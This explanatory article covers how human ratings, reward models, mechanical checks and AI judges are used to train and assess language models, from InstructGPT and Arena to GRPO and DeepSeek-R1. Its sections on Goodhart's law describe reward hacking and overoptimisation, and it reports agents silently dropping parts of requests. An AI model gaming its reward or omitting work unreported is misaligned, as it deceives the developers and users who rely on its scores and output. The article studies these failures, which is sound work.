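# Human Ratings and Automated Evaluation in Training and Assessing Frontier AI Models

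## How scores are used to train and assess AI models

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Companies that build these models score their output during training to determine which behaviour becomes more frequent. Once a model is finished, its developer, its buyers and the public use scores to judge how good it is. The scores can come from people who read answers and choose the better one, from programs that check results, or from other AI models that act as judges. Developers and researchers disagree about how much weight each source deserves.

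### Pretraining and post-training

Training happens in two phases. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict each fragment from the ones before it. Nobody has to score these predictions, because the text itself contains the right answer. The resulting model continues documents well but is poor at answering people. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a model fresh from pretraining that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if continuing a list of quiz questions.

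Post-training turns this raw model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into three kinds of work: showing the model good answers to imitate, training it towards answers people prefer, and training it on problems whose solutions a program can check. Imitation needs examples but no scores. The other two mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the total training effort. For R1, the DeepSeek model that popularised training on checkable problems, it took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. Lambert reports that the scale of post-training has grown dramatically since, so more of a model's final behaviour now depends on the choice of score.

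### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce output that raters prefer. A rater is any person who judges a model's output. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that most later work starts from. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a raw pretrained model, into an assistant named InstructGPT. They first trained the model to imitate answers people had written to about 13,000 prompts (the text a user sends to the model), then took three further steps.

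**Collecting comparisons.** OpenAI had about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, rank four to nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so 33,000 prompts produced a great many of them. OpenAI asked for rankings rather than scores out of ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had reported that people compare two things far more consistently than they give absolute scores. Even so, any two of OpenAI's trained raters agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time.

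**Fitting a reward model.** Paying people to score every attempt during reinforcement learning would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would choose. The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B is

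$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

An item's chance of being preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. If the scores are equal, each item has a 50% chance. An item that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

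The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it puts out one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The letter $\theta$ stands for its adjustable internal numbers. Training tunes them to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs that raters judged:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry formula again, which turns a score difference into a probability. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 and the other 1, it gives the rater's choice a 73% probability, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts $\theta$ to correct the mistake. OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted 72% of choices by the raters who supplied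 their training data and 70% of choices by other raters. The raters agreed with one another at about the same rate, so the reward models had little more to learn from such data.

**Training against the reward model.** The language model now writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the following quantity:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

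- $\pi$ is the language model under training, seen as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and over the answers $y$ that $\pi$ writes to them.
- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before this step.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from that copy. It is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the answers $\pi$ writes, and it is zero when the two models behave identically.
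- $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs.

With $\beta$ at 0.1, for instance, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was before training receives a penalty of about 0.23, which a higher reward must offset. The reward model is reliable only on text resembling what the raters saw, so Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which is training so hard on an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score rises.

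This last step used 31,000 prompts and no human verdicts. To assess the finished models, human raters compared their answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. The raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when comparing answers for training, but told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final assessment, because that was "what we really care about".

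### From votes to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry formula is also used in assessment, where it scores whole models instead of single answers. Its best-known user is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. Arena's *FAQ* says the site chose the formula because it is well proven for paired comparisons and easy to extend. Arena first used running updates like those in chess federations' Elo ratings, which adjust both players' ratings after each new result. In December 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an announcement by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, reported the switch to fitting the Bradley-Terry formula.

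The published numbers still look like chess ratings. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for testing AI judges, gives the conversion: multiply the Bradley-Terry score by 400 and divide by the natural logarithm of 10, which comes to about 174 rating points for each unit of score. Sites then add a constant to bring the numbers into a familiar range, a change that Arena describes as cosmetic. On this scale, with $R$ for the rating, the formula reads

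$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) calculates model ratings from 1,795,852 Arena votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side and fixing one 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1,000 points. On this scale, a 24-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, a 100-point lead means 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%.

A small lead on a leaderboard based on user votes can be real and still matter little to any one user. It takes roughly 800 head-to-head votes, not counting ties, to distinguish a 53% win rate from chance at the usual 95% confidence level. A busy site easily collects more than that, so it can confidently rank two models even when its visitors prefer their answers almost equally often.

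The formula also assumes that people's preferences follow a consistent order, which is not always true. If voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of ratings can reproduce all three results. In *Lecture 8*, a talk from a course on post-training, Lambert points out that real preferences can be circular in this way, that they shift with context and over time, and that a single number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste. These objections apply to reward models as much as to public rankings.

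The two have a lot in common generally. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics (programs that assess generated text) do one job, scoring outputs, under two names. Yet Gehrmann's count of citations found that references from one field to the other made up fewer than 10% of the total. The separation has a price. On hard cases of translation from English into Chinese, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters picked the better version 86% of the time, against 80% for OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. (For translations into English the order was reversed.)

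### Automated graders

An automated grader is a program or AI judge that scores outputs by a standard not learned from human ratings of those outputs. The simplest kind is a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. Developers call such a score a verifiable reward when they use it in training.

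For the many tasks without such a check, an AI judge can score the answers. The judge is a language model that receives one or two answers and instructions for scoring them, often in the form of a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the judge assesses each criterion separately and a formula combines the results into one number. AI judges can also replace the voters in a ranking. *JudgeArena* applies the same Bradley-Terry calculation to a judge's verdicts on 2,000 Arena comparisons among 20 models and measures how much the ratings change.

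Like automated evaluation, RLHF uses a program, the reward model, to score answers during training, and no rater sees those answers. The methods differ in where the scoring standard comes from.

| Score used in training | Where the standard comes from | What computes the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model (RLHF) | Choices that raters made earlier | A model that predicts those choices |
| Mechanical check | A known answer, or a test someone wrote | An ordinary program |
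| AI judge | Written instructions or a rubric | A language model prompted to apply them |

Human ratings and automated evaluation are not fully separate, because most models that serve as judges have themselves been trained with RLHF, and some trace of human ratings survives in their judgments. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a practical trade-off between reward models and verifiable rewards. Reward models work for almost any task but need human or other preference data and are hard to inspect, while verifiable rewards are reliable but exist only where a program can check the outcome.

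### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Suppose a call centre notices that its best staff finish the most calls per hour, and starts paying a bonus for finished calls. Some staff work faster, and others learn to hang up on difficult customers. The number of finished calls goes up, but the manager can no longer use it to tell who is good at the job. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

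Training a model on a score turns that measure into a target and pushes the model hard towards it. Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the score, without doing what the score was meant to measure. Christiano and colleagues saw this in 2017 while training a program to play the video game Pong from human comparisons. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the aim. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this, because raters could mark down the odd behaviour as it appeared.

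The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats reward models, AI judges and mechanical checks as proxies, or simplified stand-ins for what developers want. A reward model can come to favour a confident tone or tidy formatting because raters tended to approve of them. An AI judge passes on its own blind spots, and a check on the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess. The survey concludes that all three share the same underlying weakness. That seems right, but it leaves open which proxy fails least on a given task.

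The law covers several different failures, and they call for different remedies. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) recalls a division into four by the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which the call centre can illustrate:

- *Regressional*: the month's top scorer is partly just lucky, so choosing by the score also selects for luck.
- *Extremal*: finishing more calls goes with skill in the normal range, but nobody can handle 60 an hour properly.
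- *Causal*: experienced staff finish more calls, but making a novice finish more calls does not confer experience.
- *Adversarial*: someone who wants the bonus and does not care about the customers looks for ways to inflate the count.

Goodhart's law is also the main reason to keep training and assessment separate. An assessment score measures a finished model, so if one answer in ten thousand scores higher than it deserves, the final figure hardly changes. Reinforcement learning generates huge numbers of answers and reinforces the ones that score highest, so if it produces such an answer, it can make that answer common. A score that is good enough for assessment may therefore be too easy to exploit in training. A score that works for training may also be unsuitable for assessment, because a training score only has to rank answers to the same prompt correctly, whereas an assessment score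 has to be meaningful across different models and tasks.

For the same reason, developers need to assess a model with a measure they did not use to train it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which ordinary AI judges supplied the training score and a stronger judge assessed the results. As training went on, the training score kept rising while the stronger judge's score began to fall, a decline that the training score alone would not have revealed. Lambert distinguishes this problem, overoptimisation, from the more familiar one of overfitting, in which the measure is sound but the model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimised model does get better at what is measured, but the measure is wrong.

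In practice, training and assessment overlap. A developer who tries 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest assessment score is optimising for that score, though only weakly.

### History: 2017 to 2022

RLHF began in games and robotics. Researchers had earlier tried having people score a program's actions by hand, but in 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that the approach could work with modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which nobody had written a scoring rule for, by making about 900 such choices themselves in under an hour. By Lambert's account, the method moved to language models in 2019, and researchers then applied it to summarising texts, answering questions with the help of a web browser, and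 general conversation. InstructGPT followed in early 2022. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

### Four positions

ChatGPT's success made human ratings the obvious basis for post-training. Mechanical checks and AI judges have since taken over much of the work, and there are now roughly four views on what developers should use. Some people think human ratings should remain the standard, because models exist to serve people and much of what makes an answer good can only be defined by human judgment. Others would use checkable results wherever possible, because passing a test doesn't depend on anyone's taste or attention. A third group favours AI judges that apply written standards, because they can assess tasks no test covers and their criteria can be inspected. A fourth group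 would combine all three, because each has different weaknesses.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If AI judges reliably reach the verdicts that careful people would reach, there is less reason to pay people for ratings. The camps also disagree about which scores a model can game most easily, and whether anyone can fix flaws in those scores faster than models learn to exploit new ones during training. Human raters and AI judges can both face work that is too difficult for them to follow, and this problem grows as models improve. The camps also disagree about how much each verdict costs and how strongly inexpensive scores lead developers to improve whatever those scores measure.

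## The case for human ratings

Defenders of human ratings argue that models are meant to serve people, so an answer is good if it serves the person who asked, and that person can often tell whether it does. They add that nobody has written down most of what people want, and that people have to apply a standard themselves when nobody can state it. Almost anyone can tell a warm letter of condolence from a stiff one, or a logo that suits a bakery from one that suits a bank, but few could write rules that would let a program do it.

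InstructGPT was the first big success for human ratings. In 2022, OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, a model of the same size, about 85% of the time. OpenAI also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with reference answers, and InstructGPT won 78% and 79% of its comparisons with them, respectively. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to what customers asked for. Classification and question answering, which programs can score easily, made up about 18% of requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The checkable tasks that developers use today are far harder than those in FLAN and T0, so the result doesn't settle the current debate. But developers can still make the mistake of training on what is easy to score instead of what people ask for.

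### How a rating programme works

A rating programme starts with a choice of prompts. OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers, while Arena lets voters write their own. When LMSYS sorted Arena's early prompts by topic, it found about 600 clusters, the largest with only 1% of the prompts. The choice matters because easy prompts can make a stronger and a weaker model look nearly equal. LMSYS tested 30 prompts from each of several topics and had an AI judge pick the winners. GPT-4 beat the weaker Llama 2 70B 97% of the time on game programming but only 53% of the time on film recommendations.

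The organisers then decide what to tell the raters. OpenAI gave its contractors written priorities, which make ratings more consistent but also build the company's views into them. LMSYS thought it would be too hard to hold thousands of strangers to one set of criteria, so it asked them only which answer was better.

Comparisons should also be blind, because people who know which company made a model may vote for the company. Hiding the names doesn't remove every bias. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into two-model battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had handled the conversation up to then. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. For the left-hand bias, such a correction looks like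 this:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+\gamma)}}$$

Here A is the model on the left and $\gamma$ is the advantage of being on the left. If equally good models win 52% of the time from the left, $\gamma$ is about 0.08. The fit estimates $\gamma$ together with the models' scores, so voters' preference for the left no longer raises any model's score.

Next, the organisers check whether raters agree with one another. The simple percentage can mislead, because two people who ignored the answers completely would still agree some of the time. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which removes this chance agreement:

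$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$, and the agreement expected by chance is $p_e$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the 73% agreement among OpenAI's raters gives a kappa of 0.46, so they shared a standard but applied it quite differently.

Finally, someone has to combine the verdicts. A majority vote is enough to accept or reject one piece of work, but rankings and reward models need something like the Bradley-Terry formula.

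### Arena's blind votes

On Arena, a visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks a winner, declares a tie or marks both answers as bad. If neither answer is clearly better, the visitor can keep chatting before deciding. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, LMSYS had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, and 77% of the conversations were in English. LMSYS paired closely matched models more often because it takes more votes to tell them apart.

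To check the quality of the votes, LMSYS sampled 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Voters agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, which LMSYS took as support for the quality of the votes. It attributed most disagreement between the experts to prompts with no single right answer, and most of the remaining disagreement between voters and experts to voters overlooking factual errors.

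These percentages are less impressive than they look. GPT-4 Turbo was so much stronger that everyone chose it in most battles, and that alone produces a lot of agreement. The win rates in the LMSYS paper allow a rough calculation of how much, leaving ties aside:

| Who agreed | GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | Llama 2 13B | 73% | 75% | −0.07 |
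| Voters and expert 2 | Llama 2 13B | 78% | 73% | 0.18 |
| The two experts | Llama 2 13B | 90% | 79% | 0.51 |
| Voters and expert 1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 67% | 0.20 |
| Voters and expert 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 71% | 0.42 |
| The two experts | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 76% | 0.16 |

A single vote is therefore weak evidence of what a careful judge would decide, but the totals are more reassuring. Voters gave GPT-4 Turbo 81% of its battles with Llama 2 13B, and the experts gave it 87% and 89%. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, voters gave it 76% and the experts 83% and 89%. The voters found the same winner by a smaller margin, as we would expect if some votes were careless. Random clicks pull every win rate towards 50%, but enough votes still reveal the order. This only works if the errors are random. If most voters make the same mistake, collecting more votes makes the wrong answer look more certain.

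### Casual users or careful experts

Supporters of human ratings disagree about which humans to ask, mostly because of those shared mistakes. Surge AI argues that Arena's voters skim for a couple of seconds and reward long answers, bold headings and emojis. In one of its examples, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan (about 64 square inches) is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (117 square inches). Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

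That last figure is hard to interpret. Someone flipping a coin would also be wrong about half the time, so if the 500 votes were typical, Arena's votes would contain almost no information, but LMSYS's comparison suggests they contain some. Surge AI doesn't say how it chose the votes. It also sells expert ratings, and Sacra, a research site for investors, describes public benchmarks in *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* as a way for companies like Surge AI to sell data and evaluation products. Arena has a large financial stake too. In October 2026 it announced that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

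Some better evidence on ordinary users comes from tasks where they can watch the work. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people compare unnamed AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) as they operated a computer. Across 2,201 votes on 12 agents, people's preferences depended mainly on whether the agent did the task correctly, but also on how it dealt with the user and whether it fixed its own mistakes. The resulting ranking was very different from the one on fixed benchmarks. People seem to reward correctness well enough when errors are easy to see, such as a file saved in the wrong place, but an invented quotation in a fluent paragraph is much harder to spot.

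So the better rater depends on the question. Experts are the safer choice for whether a claim is true or a contract is sound. For whether a holiday plan suits a family, the person who asked knows things no expert does, and an expert grading someone else's prompt has to guess what that person wanted. Expertise didn't guarantee agreement in the LMSYS test either, where the two experts' kappa against GPT-3.5 Turbo was only 0.16. (Both groups can reward flattery, and companies can manipulate a public vote, for instance by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best score, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents.)

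### Agent Arena: judging models by people's own work

Side-by-side votes don't suit agents well. A job can take hundreds of exchanges, and few people want to do it twice to see which model was better. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models by what happens while people use them for their own work. Arena kept its vote-based rankings for other uses, such as ordinary chat.

Each new session gets one model, chosen at random, and the user doesn't learn which. If users chose the model, they might save their hardest jobs for the strongest models, which would then look worse than they are. Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of jobs and users, so a lasting difference in results comes from the model.

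Arena calculates each model's effect separately for each signal, meaning each kind of outcome it records. Let $Y_i$ be the outcome of session $i$, for example 1 if the user approved the work and 0 if not, and let $T_i$ be the model that session received. The estimated effect of model $m$ is

$$\hat\tau_m = \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=m} w_iY_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=m} w_i} - \frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i=\frac{q(T_i)}{p_i(T_i)}$$

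This is the average outcome in sessions with model $m$ minus the average over all sessions. The weights $w_i$ correct for some models appearing more often than others. Here $p_i$ is the probability that the site assigned the model, and $q$ is the model's share in a standard mix, which is normally the same for every model.

Suppose a new model gets half the sessions and two others get a quarter each. In an equal mix each would get a third, so Arena weights the new model's sessions by 2/3 and the others' by 4/3. If the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the others 60% and 50%, the weighted average is 60% and the new model's effect is +10 points. Without the weights, the average would be 62.5% and the effect would appear to be only +7.5 points, because the new model appeared more often. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight and publishes a 95% confidence interval with each estimate.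 The same method could compare tools or standing instructions by multiplying together a weight for each component, but the rankings so far compare only the main model.

Arena started with five signals and has since revised most of them. Two concern the tools an agent can call, including bash, the command line through which agents run programs.

| Signal at launch, June 2026 | What it measured | Status after 18 November 2026 |
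|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click to approve or disapprove a task | Same measure, now called Task Completion |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages | Unchanged |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the fix after correcting the agent | Since September, also credits turns that needed no correction |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needed to recover from its own error | Since October, failures per command as identified by an AI judge; now called Bash Reliability |
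| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | Retired, because leading models now rarely do this |

The 18 November update also changed the published scores. Originally, a model's score was its distance above or below the average, so it could fall because a strong rival had joined. To prevent this, Arena now ties scores to a set of established models, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements. Arena also introduced six narrower indexes and an overall one, which by then covered more than 10.9 million sessions. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models on just over a million sessions, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first at 1,487 points and Claude Opus 5.5 second at 1,380.

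According to Arena, the overall score is a plain average of the four remaining signals. Three depend on how users react and one on an AI judge's reading of command-line errors, so Agent Arena's score is mostly a human rating.

The revisions also point to a weakness in the method. Random assignment makes a comparison fair when every session counts, but the original steerability signal counted only moments when a user had corrected the agent, and bash recovery counted only sessions with an error. A model that made many mistakes therefore had many chances to score, while one that got things right the first time earned nothing. Arena rewrote both signals for this reason, but any signal that relies on users who choose to click or comment can still be biased in a similar way, since satisfied and dissatisfied users may not respond equally often. Users also can't report problems they haven't noticed,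 and Arena found that agents given requests with several parts silently dropped a part 8% of the time.

### Paid work that no program can check

Users of a free website may be happy with work that a paying client would reject. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested how often AI agents could do freelance work that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, assembled 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. Each consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median cost was $200. The largest projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

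The agent gets the brief and the files. Evaluators compare its work with the professional's, choose one of three grades, and explain their choice in writing. The grades are: a reasonable client would reject it, a client would accept it as at least as good, or it is better than the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that get either of the top two grades. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three people judge each piece independently and the majority decides.

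Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. A rubric can require a floor plan to have three bedrooms and a scale bar, and an agent can include both in a plan for a house nobody would want to live in. They switched to an overall judgment of each deliverable, which in 2025 they considered beyond any automated system. Models have improved greatly since, but people still judged every deliverable in the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

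The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%. In November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The design has two weak points. Evaluators know which work is the professional's, so anyone with a low opinion of AI could unintentionally mark the AI's work down. The 94.4% agreement that the organisers report among evaluators is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the best agent at launch failed 97.5% of projects, and two people who rejected that share of work at random would agree 95% of the time. At a success rate of 41%, chance agreement drops to about 52%, so measuring agreement again on the newest models would be a much better test of the evaluators' consistency.

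The index still strongly supports using human judgment in assessment. It offers less support for using it in training, since Scale Labs acknowledges that expert evaluation is too slow and expensive even for frequent tests of new agents.

### When raters want different things

Combining ratings into a single score is open to objection whether the raters are experts or casual users, because people want different things and the score treats their differences as noise around one correct answer. The average also depends on who the raters are. OpenAI's were about 40 contractors, and LMSYS expected Arena's early voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

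Training can make the problem worse. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a brief answer and 45% a detailed one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2. Under the RLHF training objective, the best possible model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the two answers started out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the brief one becomes $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so a 55–45 split among raters becomes an 88–12 split in what users receive. The calculation would be the same if the majority barely cared and the minority cared a great deal, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly anyone feels.

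In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that fitting one score to the preferences of people with different aims amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. They proposed training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that developers could treat a wide range as a sign that people disagree.

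Reward models can also be personalised. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar, Wan and colleagues use a handful of a person's choices to infer a short list of numbers, $z$, that summarises their tastes. The reward model then scores an answer as $r(x,y,z)$ instead of $r(x,y)$, and the language model can adapt to $z$ too. In the example above, the language model could then give brief answers to people who like them and detailed answers to everyone else.

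This addresses much of the objection for matters such as length or tone, where one person's answer affects nobody else. It doesn't help when the same rule has to apply to everyone, such as whether a model should explain how to pick a lock. Somebody has to decide whose views count and by how much, and collecting more ratings doesn't settle that. Writing a rubric doesn't avoid the decision, because whoever writes it has already chosen a side. With ratings, the organisers can at least keep the individual verdicts and see how many people disagreed.

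## The case for results that can be checked

Some results, such as the solution to an equation, can be checked without relying on anyone's preference for brief or detailed answers. Supporters of mechanical checks want developers to train and assess models on such results wherever possible. Running a program usually costs far less than paying someone to read an answer. A program also scores the same answer the same way every time, whereas even trained raters often disagree. Because the score depends only on the result, a confident tone or a compliment to the user doesn't raise it.

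Checks can also reward work that no rater could produce. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take months of computing, but checking them by multiplication takes a fraction of a second. A program that checks only the answer also gives full marks to a correct answer reached by a new method, which a rater may mark down as odd.

### Training on verifiable rewards

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training on verifiable rewards keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a check. The score is typically 1 if an attempt passes the check and 0 if it fails.

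DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem:

1. The developer picks a problem with a known answer or a set of tests.
2. The model writes a group of attempts. DeepSeek used 16 per problem.
3. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward.
4. The algorithm works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average. This is the attempt's *advantage*.
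5. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The process then repeats with new problems.

For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433$, about +1.73, and each failure gets $(0-0.25)/0.433$, about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight:

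| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all the attempts pass or all fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens often. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all 16 attempts. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, discard such groups and consider doing so crucial both early in training, when the model fails most problems, and late, when it passes most. Developers therefore need problems close to the limit of what the model can do, and harder ones as it improves. This also limits the claim that checks can reward superhuman work, because the model must occasionally find a solution before training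 can reinforce it.

The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote attempt $y_i$, and $\rho_i$ is the current version's probability of writing $y_i$ divided by the old version's. The clip function keeps $\rho_i$ within a range set by $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, making a successful attempt more than 1.2 times as likely earns no further credit in that round, which limits how much one lucky batch can change the model.

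The last term penalizes drift from the reference model, as in RLHF. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty was weak. A weak penalty makes sense when the check is mechanical, because comparing a final answer with the known solution works equally well however strange the reasoning before it is.

GRPO also takes relatively little compute. The older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional model to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

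### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without imitating worked solutions. DeepSeek gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded it equally for reaching a correct result and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both results were well above the average human contestant's. The model's solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. DeepSeek hadn't taught it to do this, but attempts in which it caught its mistakes presumably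 passed more often.

R1-Zero still depended heavily on human work. Its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek suggests that pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then select the good ones.

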